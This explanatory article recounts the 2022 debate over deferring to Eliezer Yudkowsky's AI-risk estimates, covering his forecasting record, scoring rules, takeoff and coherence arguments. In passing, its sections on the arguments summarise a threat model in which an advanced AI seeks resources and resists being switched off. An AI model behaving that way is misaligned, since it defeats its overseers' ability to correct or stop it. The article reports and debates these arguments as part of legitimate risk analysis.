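# Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasting record and the dispute over deferring to him

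## Who Eliezer Yudkowsky is and how the 2022 dispute began

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher. He is self-taught and did not attend high school or university. In 2000 he and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute first set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that the harder and more urgent task was alignment, getting such a system to pursue the aims its makers intend. He came to believe that an AGI built without alignment would kill everyone, and the institute shifted to alignment research.

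Yudkowsky made much of the early argument for taking this danger seriously. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, even a critic, Ben Garfinkel (2022), names him and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as the two people who did most to develop and spread the concern. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he told his audience, "I more or less founded the field two decades ago," and added that he considered himself to have failed. His other large work is the Sequences, several hundred essays on how to reason well, most of them from 2006 to 2009. They taught people to hold beliefs as probabilities and to revise them as evidence comes in. In 2009 he started LessWrong, the forum that grew up around the essays. Most of the 2022 dispute took place there and on the Effective Altruism Forum, the meeting place of a movement that tries to find the most useful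 ways to spend money and careers. Many people on both sites were used to judging beliefs by probability and evidence, and some eventually judged Yudkowsky's own claims that way.

### From the MIRI conversations to June 2022

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky talked with a group of invitees in a chatroom, and MIRI later published the log as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. In its summary, MIRI says he saw the situation as "incredibly grim". He thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising research ideas left. He thought success would now require a "positive model violation", meaning that his understanding of the problem would have to be wrong in a way that made the problem easier. The log opens with an estimate by his colleague Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, that AGI had around an 85% chance of arriving by 2070. People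 in the field call forecasts of when AGI or a comparable system will arrive *timelines*. A person's timelines don't determine whether they expect disaster.

A longer series of chats followed, from September to November 2021. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists participants including Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Much of the discussion was about *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Christiano argued for a soft takeoff. In MIRI's summary, he thought that systems such as the language model GPT-3 were essentially AGI technology already, and that developers would scale them up over decades with gradual and fairly predictable effects. Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff. He thought that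 nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that it would probably arrive as a surprise, and that the step from there to a system able to save or destroy the world would be very quick.

The value of past predictions also came up in these exchanges. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), the last log, which MIRI published on 2 March 2022, reproduces a remark Yudkowsky made in the public discussion of an earlier log. He suggested that his correspondent was putting probability theory in the same category as Newton's theory of gravity. Newton's theory earned trust through bold advance predictions, such as the existence of Neptune, and people learn to expect the same of any powerful theory. This matters to the later dispute because, if Yudkowsky's picture of AI is more like probability theory, a short list of successful forecasts counts against it much less.

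On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted the essay that most readers remember, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", on LessWrong. The title was an April Fool's joke, but the outlook was serious. A reply on the same forum, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises the essay in three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work; people should nonetheless maximise the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to adopt the frame of mind that Yudkowsky called dying with dignity. (Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. On that scale a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as a rise from 1% to 2%, so work can look worth doing even when the chance is tiny.) The reply did not dispute the estimate of doom, but it disagreed with the third claim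 and called the framing demotivating.

Others criticized Yudkowsky's standing as a forecaster. On 20 May the pseudonymous LessWrong user Jotto999 (2022) complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky kept implying that he had a record of successful prediction, though he had never put it in a form anyone could score.

In *AGI Ruin*, published on 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) set out the reasons for his pessimism in a long numbered list. He called alignment lethally difficult, but he was not asking for perfect or provable safety. He would have settled for a powerful AGI that carried out one great engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought existing techniques were not on course to deliver even that. He considered the problem soluble in principle, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years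 in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He argued that engineers learn by failing and trying again, but that the first serious failure with a sufficiently capable system would leave nobody to try again. He thought restraint by the leading developer would gain little time, because he expected five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first actor being able to do so.

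Garfinkel and Christiano each published an answer on 19 June 2022. Garfinkel, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Yudkowsky's record of technological forecasts was mixed at best and gave no reason to weight his risk estimates above those of other clever people who had thought about the subject for a long time. Christiano listed specific agreements and disagreements with "AGI Ruin", crediting Yudkowsky with a good deal but disputing much of his confidence. The two answers seem to have been less coordinated than their timing suggests. Garfinkel wrote most of his post after the April essay, and he later explained that it drew on an older impression. Some years before, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the AI-risk community, and had come away thinking worse of Yudkowsky's record than he had expected to. Ngo, commenting under Garfinkel's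 post, told people to read Christiano's instead. Garfinkel agreed that Christiano's was more useful, but he did not think readers had to choose, since non-experts form their views partly from arguments and partly from trust in the people who make them.

Garfinkel worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, and dealt with prospective donors on the forum on its behalf. He had already criticised the classic arguments for AI risk in talks and in a long podcast interview, while agreeing that the risk deserved serious attention. Christiano had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and he had been Yudkowsky's main opponent on takeoff in the MIRI conversations. All three men thought that AI might kill everyone, but they disagreed about how likely that was and how much Yudkowsky's opinion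 should count in estimating it.

### What hung on the answer

A *credence* is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Garfinkel's credence in an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently wrecks its prospects, was a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. Yudkowsky's was close to 100%. Many readers could not judge the technical arguments behind this difference, and the natural shortcut for them was *deference*, which means moving one's beliefs or actions toward someone else's because that person holds them, apart from the arguments given. Yudkowsky had not asked for this, and Garfinkel points out that Yudkowsky had often warned against it and had written at enormous length so that people could check his reasoning. People deferred anyway, and Garfinkel had even encountered the idea that Yudkowsky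 was virtually the only person able to think clearly about the problem.

Garfinkel worried most about newcomers, who tend to know a few famous names and may have little idea how widely opinions vary. He also worried about cascades, in which one person takes the estimate from Yudkowsky, a second takes it from the first, and a third hears what sound like two independent opinions. He thought that if the estimate was far too high, the community would neglect other dangers, new members would suffer needless anxiety, and outsiders would dismiss the subject as irrational or cultish.

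Ngo doubted that the exact number mattered so much, and Shah replied with a list of decisions in which it did: whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI, what to give students who are new to the field to read, and whether someone looking for useful work should take up technical alignment or try to create a culture of secrecy inside the AI companies.

Biosecurity spending meant to stop a pandemic from ending humanity achieves its goal only if AI does not end humanity anyway, so its value is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of doom from AI. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky's p was something like 99.99%, which leaves one ten-thousandth of the value. Shah's own p was below 50%, which leaves more than half. Someone who deferred to Yudkowsky would therefore value the same grant at less than one five-thousandth of what Shah would. The gap was smaller for reading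 lists. Shah supposed that Yudkowsky would give a representative set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping a beginner become an effective researcher, while Shah would say more than 50%.

Ngo objected that it makes no sense to adopt Yudkowsky's view of how much AI matters without also adopting his view of how little money can do about it, which would weaken the case for spending on AI. Ngo also pointed out that nobody in the discussion was proposing to adopt the literal 99.99%. Ngo thought that correcting for overconfidence, say by halving a credence of 90% to 45%, would change few grants in a field as uncertain as alignment. That seems right for grants within alignment, but less so for money that could go to other causes. If the 90% is the probability of doom itself, halving it raises the chance of survival from 10% to 55%, which makes work on every other threat to humanity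 more than five times as valuable.

### Calibration and the two scores

People who ask whether a forecaster deserves this kind of trust usually start with *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often such claims prove true. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely happen. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Someone who answers 50% to every question on a list is perfectly calibrated if half the answers turn out to be yes, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which half.

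For that reason forecasters also score each prediction. Let p be the probability that a person stated, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared gap between the two:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better, and a permanent answer of 50% always earns 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of whatever probability the person gave to the thing that actually happened:

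Log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

The log score is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. Suppose someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen. Their Brier score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have received for saying 50%. Their log score is ln(0.3), or −1.20, compared with ln(0.5), or −0.69, for a 50% forecast.

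| Stated probability | Brier score, event fails | Log score, event fails | Brier score, event happens | Log score, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |

The bottom row shows how the two scores differ. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, so a wrong 99% scores only twice as badly as a wrong 70%. On the log score it does nearly four times as badly, and a wrong 100% is infinitely bad. Under both rules, people get their best expected score by announcing their real credence. If that credence is q and they announce p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. One result is very little evidence of anyone's skill, so forecasters average over many.

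Applying these formulas to the estimate that started the 2022 dispute cannot settle it. If the century ends without a catastrophe, a credence of 99.99% will earn a log score of −9.21, while a credence of 4% will earn −0.04, and the result would count heavily against Yudkowsky. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to confirm that he was right. Anyone judging his forecasting in 2022 therefore had to use his predictions about other things, some of them made more than twenty years earlier.

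## The case that his record does not justify special deference

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argues only that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no extra weight. He recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments and doesn't claim that his own forecasts have been better. In a footnote, he suggests that a non-expert could rely on the average view of clever people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on the subject. He acknowledges that this approach is flawed because some of these people deserve more weight than others, and because people who choose to spend years on AI risk may lean toward high estimates to begin with.

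The choice of weights makes a large difference. Suppose twelve researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. Weighting all thirteen equally gives an average of about 12%, while giving Yudkowsky half of the total weight gives 52%. Garfinkel's own estimate, which he said was quite volatile, is close to that of the twelve, so a reader who followed his advice would still end up with a higher estimate than his.

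He supports the claim with six examples.

| What Yudkowsky believed or did | When | How Garfinkel classes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and kill everyone by default | 1999 | Fairly clear miss |
| His own small team had a substantial chance of building AGI by about 2010 | 2001 | Fairly clear miss |
| A small team with little computing power could set off a sudden leap in AI | 2008 | Disputable |
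| The early arguments for AI risk were close to decisive | Early 2010s | Disputable |
| "Coherence arguments" gave strong support to the case for AI risk | Mid-2010s | Disputable |
| He has not publicly taken his earlier misses into account | Up to 2022 | A point about the record itself |

Garfinkel reads these as signs of a habit of making dramatic claims with too much confidence, and he does not turn them into a score. He argues from the resemblance between two beliefs. In 1999, Yudkowsky had an unusually high credence that a new technology would soon kill everyone. He had thought about it a great deal and planned his working life around it. In 2022, he held the same kind of belief about AI. If the habit produced the first belief, it may also have produced the second, and readers should then give the second less weight.

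No event has shown Yudkowsky to be wrong in the two examples about arguments, so readers have to judge the arguments themselves. The examples count against him only if the arguments were weaker than he thought. Garfinkel accepts this and tells readers who find his criticisms unfair to disregard the examples.

Garfinkel admits in a heading that he cherry-picked the list. He expected a full survey to give a better impression of Yudkowsky, and he thinks it is normally bad practice to pick out someone's failures. He considered it fair here because many people already held Yudkowsky in very high regard and because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. Garfinkel had not fully read some of the works he summarised, and Yudkowsky had not had time to check the post, so Garfinkel saw about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something.

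One commenter answered with an analogy. Alice has a reputation for being very moral, and someone hires an investigator to list the bad things she has done. The list shows that she has done some bad things, which nobody had doubted. To learn more from it, a reader would need to know how hard the investigator looked, how long a list to expect, and how much good Alice had done. Similarly, the six examples are evidence of bias only to the extent that a biased forecaster is more likely to leave such examples than a sound forecaster who wrote as much. If a search through twenty years of any bold writer's opinions would turn up six, readers learn very little about bias from them. The examples do still show that Yudkowsky's judgement about technology is fallible, which was news to the newcomers Garfinkel had in mind.

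### The early arguments for AI risk

Garfinkel thinks that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky's arguments pointed to a real risk but had gaps too large to support a high credence in extinction, and that Yudkowsky's public writing made them look more rigorous than they were. Yudkowsky has recalled that his credence at the time was "around the 50% range". Garfinkel says the arguments available then could not justify that number, but he does not say it was wrong.

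The gap he discusses most concerns takeoff. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky rested the case on three claims:

- The orthogonality thesis: intelligence can serve almost any compact goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind.
- Instrumental convergence: a machine that wants only to make paperclips would still have a reason to harm people, because it could turn their atoms into paperclips.
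- Rapid gain and large differences in capability: AI systems may become much more capable very quickly, or end up far ahead of people, or both.

Yudkowsky concluded that the three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem. Garfinkel finds the same reliance on speed in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which devotes two chapters to fast takeoff and the decisive lead it might give one project before discussing such a system's goals. A slow takeoff would weaken this version of the case, because people would have longer to find and fix faults in weaker systems, and no single project would be likely to get so far ahead. Garfinkel observes that many researchers have since moved away from the idea of a sudden takeoff, and he cites a survey in which most researchers gave the classic scenario less weight than they had when they entered the field. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied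 that they may have come to think other disasters more likely, including ones with many competing AI systems.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the early arguments. He found them tight enough to establish the basic risk, put his own probability of doom above 50%, and concluded that Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident. He could not remember any text that made fast takeoff a necessary premise, and he doubted that it mattered much to the arguments whether takeoff lasted one week or four years. Garfinkel answered by citing the Caplan exchange and the titles of several well-known papers from MIRI's circle, most of which contain the words "intelligence explosion". Habryka then agreed that the classic arguments assumed a takeoff of between one week and ten years. He thought things would look very different if AI spent more than five years at around human level, but he knew of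 few people who expected that.

After that exchange the two men no longer disagreed much about what the old arguments had assumed, but they still disagreed about whether anyone in those years had good enough reason to be confident of the assumption. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought they did. He argued that two facts justified a very high probability of hard takeoff: general intelligence has been enormously powerful in human history, and human thinking is full of obvious flaws that a machine need not share. Garfinkel later restated his position more carefully, saying it would have been unreasonable to be very confident of a fast takeoff in the early or middle 2000s because its advocates had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. As evidence he pointed to the people who became more sympathetic to slow takeoff after others published those counterarguments. He added that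 he was not claiming a consensus against fast takeoff.

The 50% probability of doom that Garfinkel quotes gives this example little support. Someone who thinks doom is as likely as not can hardly be said to treat the argument for it as decisive. If doom required all three of the claims put to Caplan, and the claims were independent, a credence of about 80% in each would imply a 50% chance of doom (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The charge that Yudkowsky treated the arguments as nearly decisive therefore depends on the tone of his writing. The outcome will also do little to show that 50% was a bad forecast, since a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not doom occurs.

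### Coherence arguments

A coherence argument starts from the losses that inconsistent choices cause. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap they prefer. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a plum, then the plum for a pear, and then the pear for an apple. They have an apple again but are three pennies poorer, and they would make the same trades again. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives the general form of the argument, which is that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a *dominated* strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation is certain to do better.

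The best-known formal result of this kind is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles. If the agent can compare any two gambles, never prefers them in a circle, and meets two more technical conditions, then there is a function u, called its utility function, that gives each outcome a number such that

the agent prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when E[u(A)] > E[u(B)]

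Here E is the average over a gamble's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of u.

Garfinkel's example is Yudkowsky's 2016 introductory talk on AI risk, which rests on an argument of this kind. In a comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Shah described the reasoning he objects to: an intelligent AI will avoid dominated strategies better than people do, so it will look to us as if it maximises a utility function. On this reasoning, it will then seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal, and the result is doom.

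Shah's objection is that the step from "maximises a utility function" to "pursues a goal" fails. Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a machine that does nothing but spin in a circle, and write h* for the complete history of what it does. Now define

u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and u(h) = 0 for every other history

The spinning machine maximises this function perfectly, yet it does not seek resources and has no plan that people could interfere with. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the objection that, because every behaviour maximises some utility function and some behaviours are not goal-directed, maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. An argument that a machine would be dangerous needs a further reason to expect its utility function to concern the state of the world and not merely its own movements.

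People who defend coherence arguments mostly accept that much. The same *Comment* calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that he misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour. Bensinger nonetheless called Garfinkel's verdict on coherence arguments completely wrong, citing *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) by Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts. Grace defends a pressure toward goal-directed behaviour, which is a weaker claim than a logical guarantee. Such a pressure might be enough to worry about, but how much to worry depends on its strength, which the theorem does not quantify.

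In Yudkowsky's defence, Habryka said he had spent more than five hours looking into the question while discussing it with Shah and Ngo, and had not found Yudkowsky or others at MIRI arguing that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was sufficient by itself. He thought the core of the argument was competition and economic efficiency. On this account, systems that waste resources lose to systems that don't, so the AI systems that prevail will tend to use resources consistently toward some end. Habryka thought some readers had misunderstood this, but that Yudkowsky had not argued for their mistaken version.

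Shah partly agreed. He described another route from coherence to danger that he found more plausible, though much less plausible than Yudkowsky seems to find it. Coherence arguments suggest that getting things done can usually be separated into beliefs about the world and goals. People will build AI systems to get things done, so those systems will probably have separate beliefs and goals, and if the goals are bad, the systems will be dangerous. Shah thought the 2016 talk would lead most listeners to the bad version of the argument, and said that similar rhetoric had led him to believe it for a while. But he also thought someone with the better version in mind might give such a talk if they compressed the argument too far.

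If Shah is right about that, Yudkowsky may only have explained himself poorly, which is a much smaller fault in a forecaster than basing a prediction of doom on a bad inference. Garfinkel added a link to Shah's comment in the post. He later wrote that he had not considered the more favourable reading, and that on further reflection he might remove the example. Others have continued the wider argument. AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments*, an index of posts on the subject, includes one by Elliott Thornley called "There are no coherence theorems" and one by Alex Turner called "When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives". Because researchers still dispute whether the theorems exist, the theorems are a poor basis for judging Yudkowsky.

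### Whether he has acknowledged his errors

Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003 and has written at length about his early mistakes. Garfinkel knew this, but remembered those essays as mostly explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about misaligned AI. He could not find a statement by Yudkowsky that he had wrongly expected nanotechnology to end the world and had changed how he forecast the danger from AI as a result. Garfinkel said this made him trust Yudkowsky's current judgements less.

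Habryka pointed out that this complaint is hard to apply to the whole list, because Yudkowsky still believes what he said in the three disputable cases and so could not sincerely list them as errors. A critic can argue that he is wrong about them, but cannot also blame him for not admitting it. The complaint therefore applies only to the forecasts of 1999 and 2001. It has some force there, because a forecaster who explains what went wrong gives others a reason to expect better next time. Habryka thought Yudkowsky had done this, and quoted a passage that he read as Yudkowsky admitting he had known nothing about cognitive biases and had not yet learned to put probability distributions on things.

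### What Garfinkel withdrew and what he kept

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a long list of second thoughts, the largest of which concerned his central thesis. The post had granted that Yudkowsky's views might deserve extra weight because he had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel believed that the bad examples at least cancelled out these two reasons, but he had said so without weighing them against each other. He now accepted that readers could fairly call the thesis "importantly under-supported". He wrote that he should have either defended it or presented the post as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates are.

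Given this concession, the post's evidence of overconfidence is a reason to trust Yudkowsky less than before, but it doesn't show how much less. A reader who began by giving him ten times the weight of other researchers might reasonably reduce that to five, but Garfinkel offered no argument for reducing it to one.

He also explained that he had taken the examples that came to mind first, when he planned to claim that some dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He then realised that he could not defend this claim, and that a longer search might well turn up better predictions. A thorough search would have taken more time than he wanted to spend, so he kept the examples and called them cherry-picked. Even so, he used the phrase "at each stage" again in his second thoughts. A commenter fairly objected that the two clearest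 misses both came from the same very early stage. Without the examples that depend on unsettled arguments, the list contains two failed forecasts, which Yudkowsky made two years apart in his early twenties.

Garfinkel still thought needless alarm about AI could do serious harm, and he added that there was a small chance it would lead someone to do something drastic and destructive. He also still thought the track records of influential thinkers should be open to public discussion, and that Yudkowsky's showed a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He denied that being early to an idea, or having done good in the world, is enough to earn someone much extra deference.

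He also stood by his claim that many people were deferring to Yudkowsky. His evidence was the strong reaction to the "Death with Dignity" essay, which contained no substantial new argument for doom. Bensinger replied that the essay followed hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the MIRI conversations, so readers were not reacting to Yudkowsky's authority alone. Another commenter doubted that many of them had read those conversations, which were long and badly organised, and suggested that people can read the arguments on both sides and still rely on Yudkowsky to weigh them. It seems likely that many readers did this, though neither side had data on it.

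### Other versions of the criticism

Some critics reached a similar conclusion for other reasons. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's track record was excellent and would not have used it against him. He would instead have warned people about Yudkowsky's arrogance, his failure to explain some of his important views clearly, an apparent bias toward pessimism, and unreasonably high credences in doom. He advised moving toward Yudkowsky's conclusions without adopting his probabilities.

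Another critic argued that the combined judgement of many experts often beats that of the best single expert, so even someone with the best individual record in the field should not outweigh the rest when he disagrees sharply with them. This argument does not depend on showing that Yudkowsky's past forecasts failed. It supports Garfinkel's thesis better than several of Garfinkel's own examples do, although it assumes that the other experts have thought about the question independently and with some care.

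A third commenter cited Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky called it "an obvious fact" for anyone who understood the basics. The commenter granted that many-worlds may well be right and objected only to the certainty. He used made-up numbers to illustrate, supposing that Yudkowsky was 99.99999% confident when the evidence allowed 99.9%. On the log score, the extra confidence would gain Yudkowsky about 0.001 if many-worlds is true, and would lower his score from −6.9 to −16.1 if it is false. Christiano answered that this was not really a matter of track record, because nothing had happened since 2008 to settle the question. He did agree that Yudkowsky was overconfident and had been wrong to compare many-worlds with the claim that the Earth goes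 round the Sun.

In August 2023, a post titled "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong" appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, the site that Yudkowsky founded. It links to Garfinkel's post and has a score of 47 on the Effective Altruism Forum and −32 on LessWrong.

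## The case in defence of his record

Several people who defended Yudkowsky in the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* agreed that some readers relied on him too much. Ngo said so in his first comment. Bensinger thought that people in effective altruism deferred far too much to everyone, including Yudkowsky, and should build more models of their own. But these defenders disputed Garfinkel's inference from a handful of mistakes that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no extra weight.

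### The price of working on new questions

Ngo called that conclusion transparently false. He regarded Yudkowsky as one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and argued that breaking ground in a new field is very different from forecasting the weather. A weather forecaster answers the same question every day and soon learns the answer, while someone who comes early to a subject has to work out which questions to ask and will get some of the answers wrong. "A mixed track record is the price of entry," Ngo wrote. He thought researchers with clean records mostly had them because they had never made large claims, often for lack of the early insights such claims require.

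Counting a researcher's failures can mislead if it ignores how many claims they made. Suppose two researchers each have a 30% chance of being wrong whenever they make a bold claim, but one makes twenty such claims and the other makes two. The first will be wrong about six times on average, while the second has a 49% chance of never being wrong (0.7 × 0.7). But if the first researcher had given every claim a 99% chance of being right, six failures in twenty would still show bad calibration. Garfinkel mainly criticised Yudkowsky for excessive confidence, and the newness of a subject is usually a reason to be less confident about it.

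Ngo also doubted that critics were comparing the same kind of view. A person's *inside view* is what they conclude from their own model of a question, before allowing for other people's disagreement. Their *all-things-considered view* also takes in the opinions of others and the chance that their own model is wrong. Suppose two researchers have models that both give an event a 90% chance. One announces 90%, while the other notices that most colleagues say 10% and announces 50%. If the event doesn't happen, the first gets a log score of −2.30 and the second gets −0.69, though their models were equally wrong. Ngo feared that people who judge by such scores will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, while those who think for themselves in public lose influence. He said it was hard to tell from Yudkowsky's tone whether his inside views were worse calibrated than other people's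 or whether he voiced them more often.

This affects how to read his estimate of doom. Shah had used 99.99%, a figure he had only heard second-hand. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered estimate was less extreme. Another participant put it at around 95% and explained that the higher figures left out "miracles", meaning they assumed none of Yudkowsky's claims would prove too pessimistic. The same participant called quoting probabilities this way wildly bad practice. If the century ends without a catastrophe, a credence of 95% will earn a log score of −3.00, about a third of the penalty for 99.99%.

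In reply to Ngo, Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but did not think this gave people a reason to weigh his risk estimates above those of other researchers, such as Ngo himself. By 2022 the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%. Garfinkel drew a comparison with the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory. The first person to take that theory seriously, when others dismissed it, is not necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true.

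Garfinkel gave several reasons why the originator of an idea might be a poor judge of it. Originators may grow attached to their theories. Some are early only because they were confident before the evidence justified it. People who start out sceptical and later change their minds have also shown some open-mindedness, which people who held the view all along have had less occasion to show. Even so, he thought originators deserved somewhat more deference than others, all else being equal.

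Ngo's argument is a better reason to read Yudkowsky than to adopt his probabilities, and Ngo mainly used it that way. He recommended moving in the general direction of Yudkowsky's views, but accepted that Yudkowsky's confidence should be given less weight. He later developed this position into a general theory of deference.

### Whether other people's records would look as bad

Habryka objected to how Garfinkel had chosen his examples. He said he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. He thought the readers most likely to lower their opinion of Yudkowsky were people who trusted everyone too much, and that a list about one man would not change their trust in the others. He would have preferred a post that named three disagreements about AI and argued them through. He also complained that the title led readers to expect an even-handed study of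 deference. Garfinkel replied that he had chosen a bland title to keep the discussion calm, which might have been a mistake, and pointed to his warnings about cherry-picking.

If Habryka is right about other leading figures, the list is almost useless for deciding whom to trust. Garfinkel conceded that this objection deserved thought, but he answered that at least one example was very unusual, because few people in their late teens or early twenties decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to deal with it and give years of their lives to the work. Bensinger drew the opposite lesson from the same facts, since he thought worse of people who hold alarming beliefs and do nothing about them.

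Garfinkel's answer covers the early forecasts but not the three disputable examples, since many people who write about AI have trusted an argument too much. Habryka's claim is also weak as it stands, because the only comparable list he offered was of his own opinions from his schooldays. A fair test would be to spend the same number of hours looking for mistakes by each of several prolific writers and compare the results.

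One of Garfinkel's supporters found this line of defence perverse. The commenter argued that in any complex field, people whose extreme claims turn out false should lose credibility when they make more, and that demanding that every argument be judged in isolation is special pleading. Bensinger replied that people often use "extreme" both for claims that sound weird and for claims that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. He thought Yudkowsky's views were merely weird. He asked why anyone should start out expecting that people will never build generally intelligent machines, or that such machines will make little difference if they do.

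### Judging the reasoning itself

Bensinger thought that the visible quality of a person's reasoning mattered at least as much as their past predictions. He would also count *retrodictions*, which are after-the-fact claims that one's theory had implied an event. Nobody can yet run a simple experiment on a superintelligent machine or watch how a closely similar process ends. On questions that can't be tested in these ways, Bensinger said, people who refuse to judge arguments discard most of their evidence about whom to believe.

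One example is the dispute over many-worlds, which no experiment has settled. A former professional physicist wrote that wherever Yudkowsky's essays discussed physics, they reached the same conclusions he had, even on topics where he considered the specialist literature a mess, and that this considerably increased his respect for Yudkowsky. Christiano was also inclined to give a little credit, because the essays had held up well for readers who knew much more about the subject than Yudkowsky did when he wrote them. The commenter who had raised the example pointed out that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had praised the essays too, but had suggested a specific technical misunderstanding that might explain their excessive confidence.

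The physicist believed that many-worlds was plainly correct, and concluded that Yudkowsky deserved more credit for having been more certain. Bensinger agreed with him about the physics but not about the scoring. He gave the example of someone who says a coin has a 99.9999999% chance of landing heads, and turns out to be right. That person would get a nearly perfect log score, but a sensible observer would conclude that they were joking or that they reason very badly, because no evidence about a coin could justify so high a number. Bensinger did not think Yudkowsky had gone that far on many-worlds, but he accepted that someone can be right and still lose credibility through overconfidence.

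Evidence of this kind is hard for a newcomer to use. Most people reading about AI risk cannot check the arguments the way the physicist could check the physics. Those who can may still judge reasoning to be good mainly when they already agree with its conclusion. Garfinkel wrote mainly for newcomers, and said that track records become less relevant the more deeply someone has studied the question. He and Bensinger disagreed less than it seems, because Bensinger was describing how researchers should judge each other.

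Someone who cannot judge the arguments can still look at whether capable people accept them. One commenter gave the example of Soares, who came to AI safety much later than Yudkowsky and reportedly held a similar model and probability of doom. Another commenter replied that Soares was hardly independent evidence, since MIRI would probably not have made him its director if he had disagreed.

### Being early about AI risk

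The commenter who thought Yudkowsky's record was excellent wrote that, from about 2004 to 2014, deferring to him on AGI and its risks would have been better than deferring to anyone else in the world. The commenter later edited this to put Bostrom slightly ahead. The commenter also likened Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, the physicist who warned early about the atomic bomb. Szilard wrongly predicted that the Nazis would win the war, but he foresaw the bomb and the danger it posed to everyone several years before others did.

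The same commenter thought Yudkowsky's advantage had shrunk. Over the last ten years, Bostrom, Shulman and perhaps a few others had done as well, and over the last five, about a dozen people arguably had somewhat better records. This is close to Garfinkel's own advice for 2022. In one reply, he asked readers not to give Yudkowsky outsized weight compared with "the next dozen people" they might be inclined to trust. Someone can think Yudkowsky was the best guide in 2008, when very few people had studied the question, and still see no reason to favour his estimate after many others had studied it too.

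Gwern argued that critics forget how bad the alternatives were. He recalled that AI researchers' opinions about the dangers were terrible in the 1990s. Even on SL4, a mailing list for people with unusually radical ideas about AI, many insisted that any intelligent machine would automatically share human values. Garfinkel had cited a survey of researchers' views on the classic disaster scenario, and Gwern answered that the organisations in the survey would not exist without Yudkowsky. He said that if a small retreat from Yudkowsky's views counts against him, the much larger earlier movement toward them must count in his favour.

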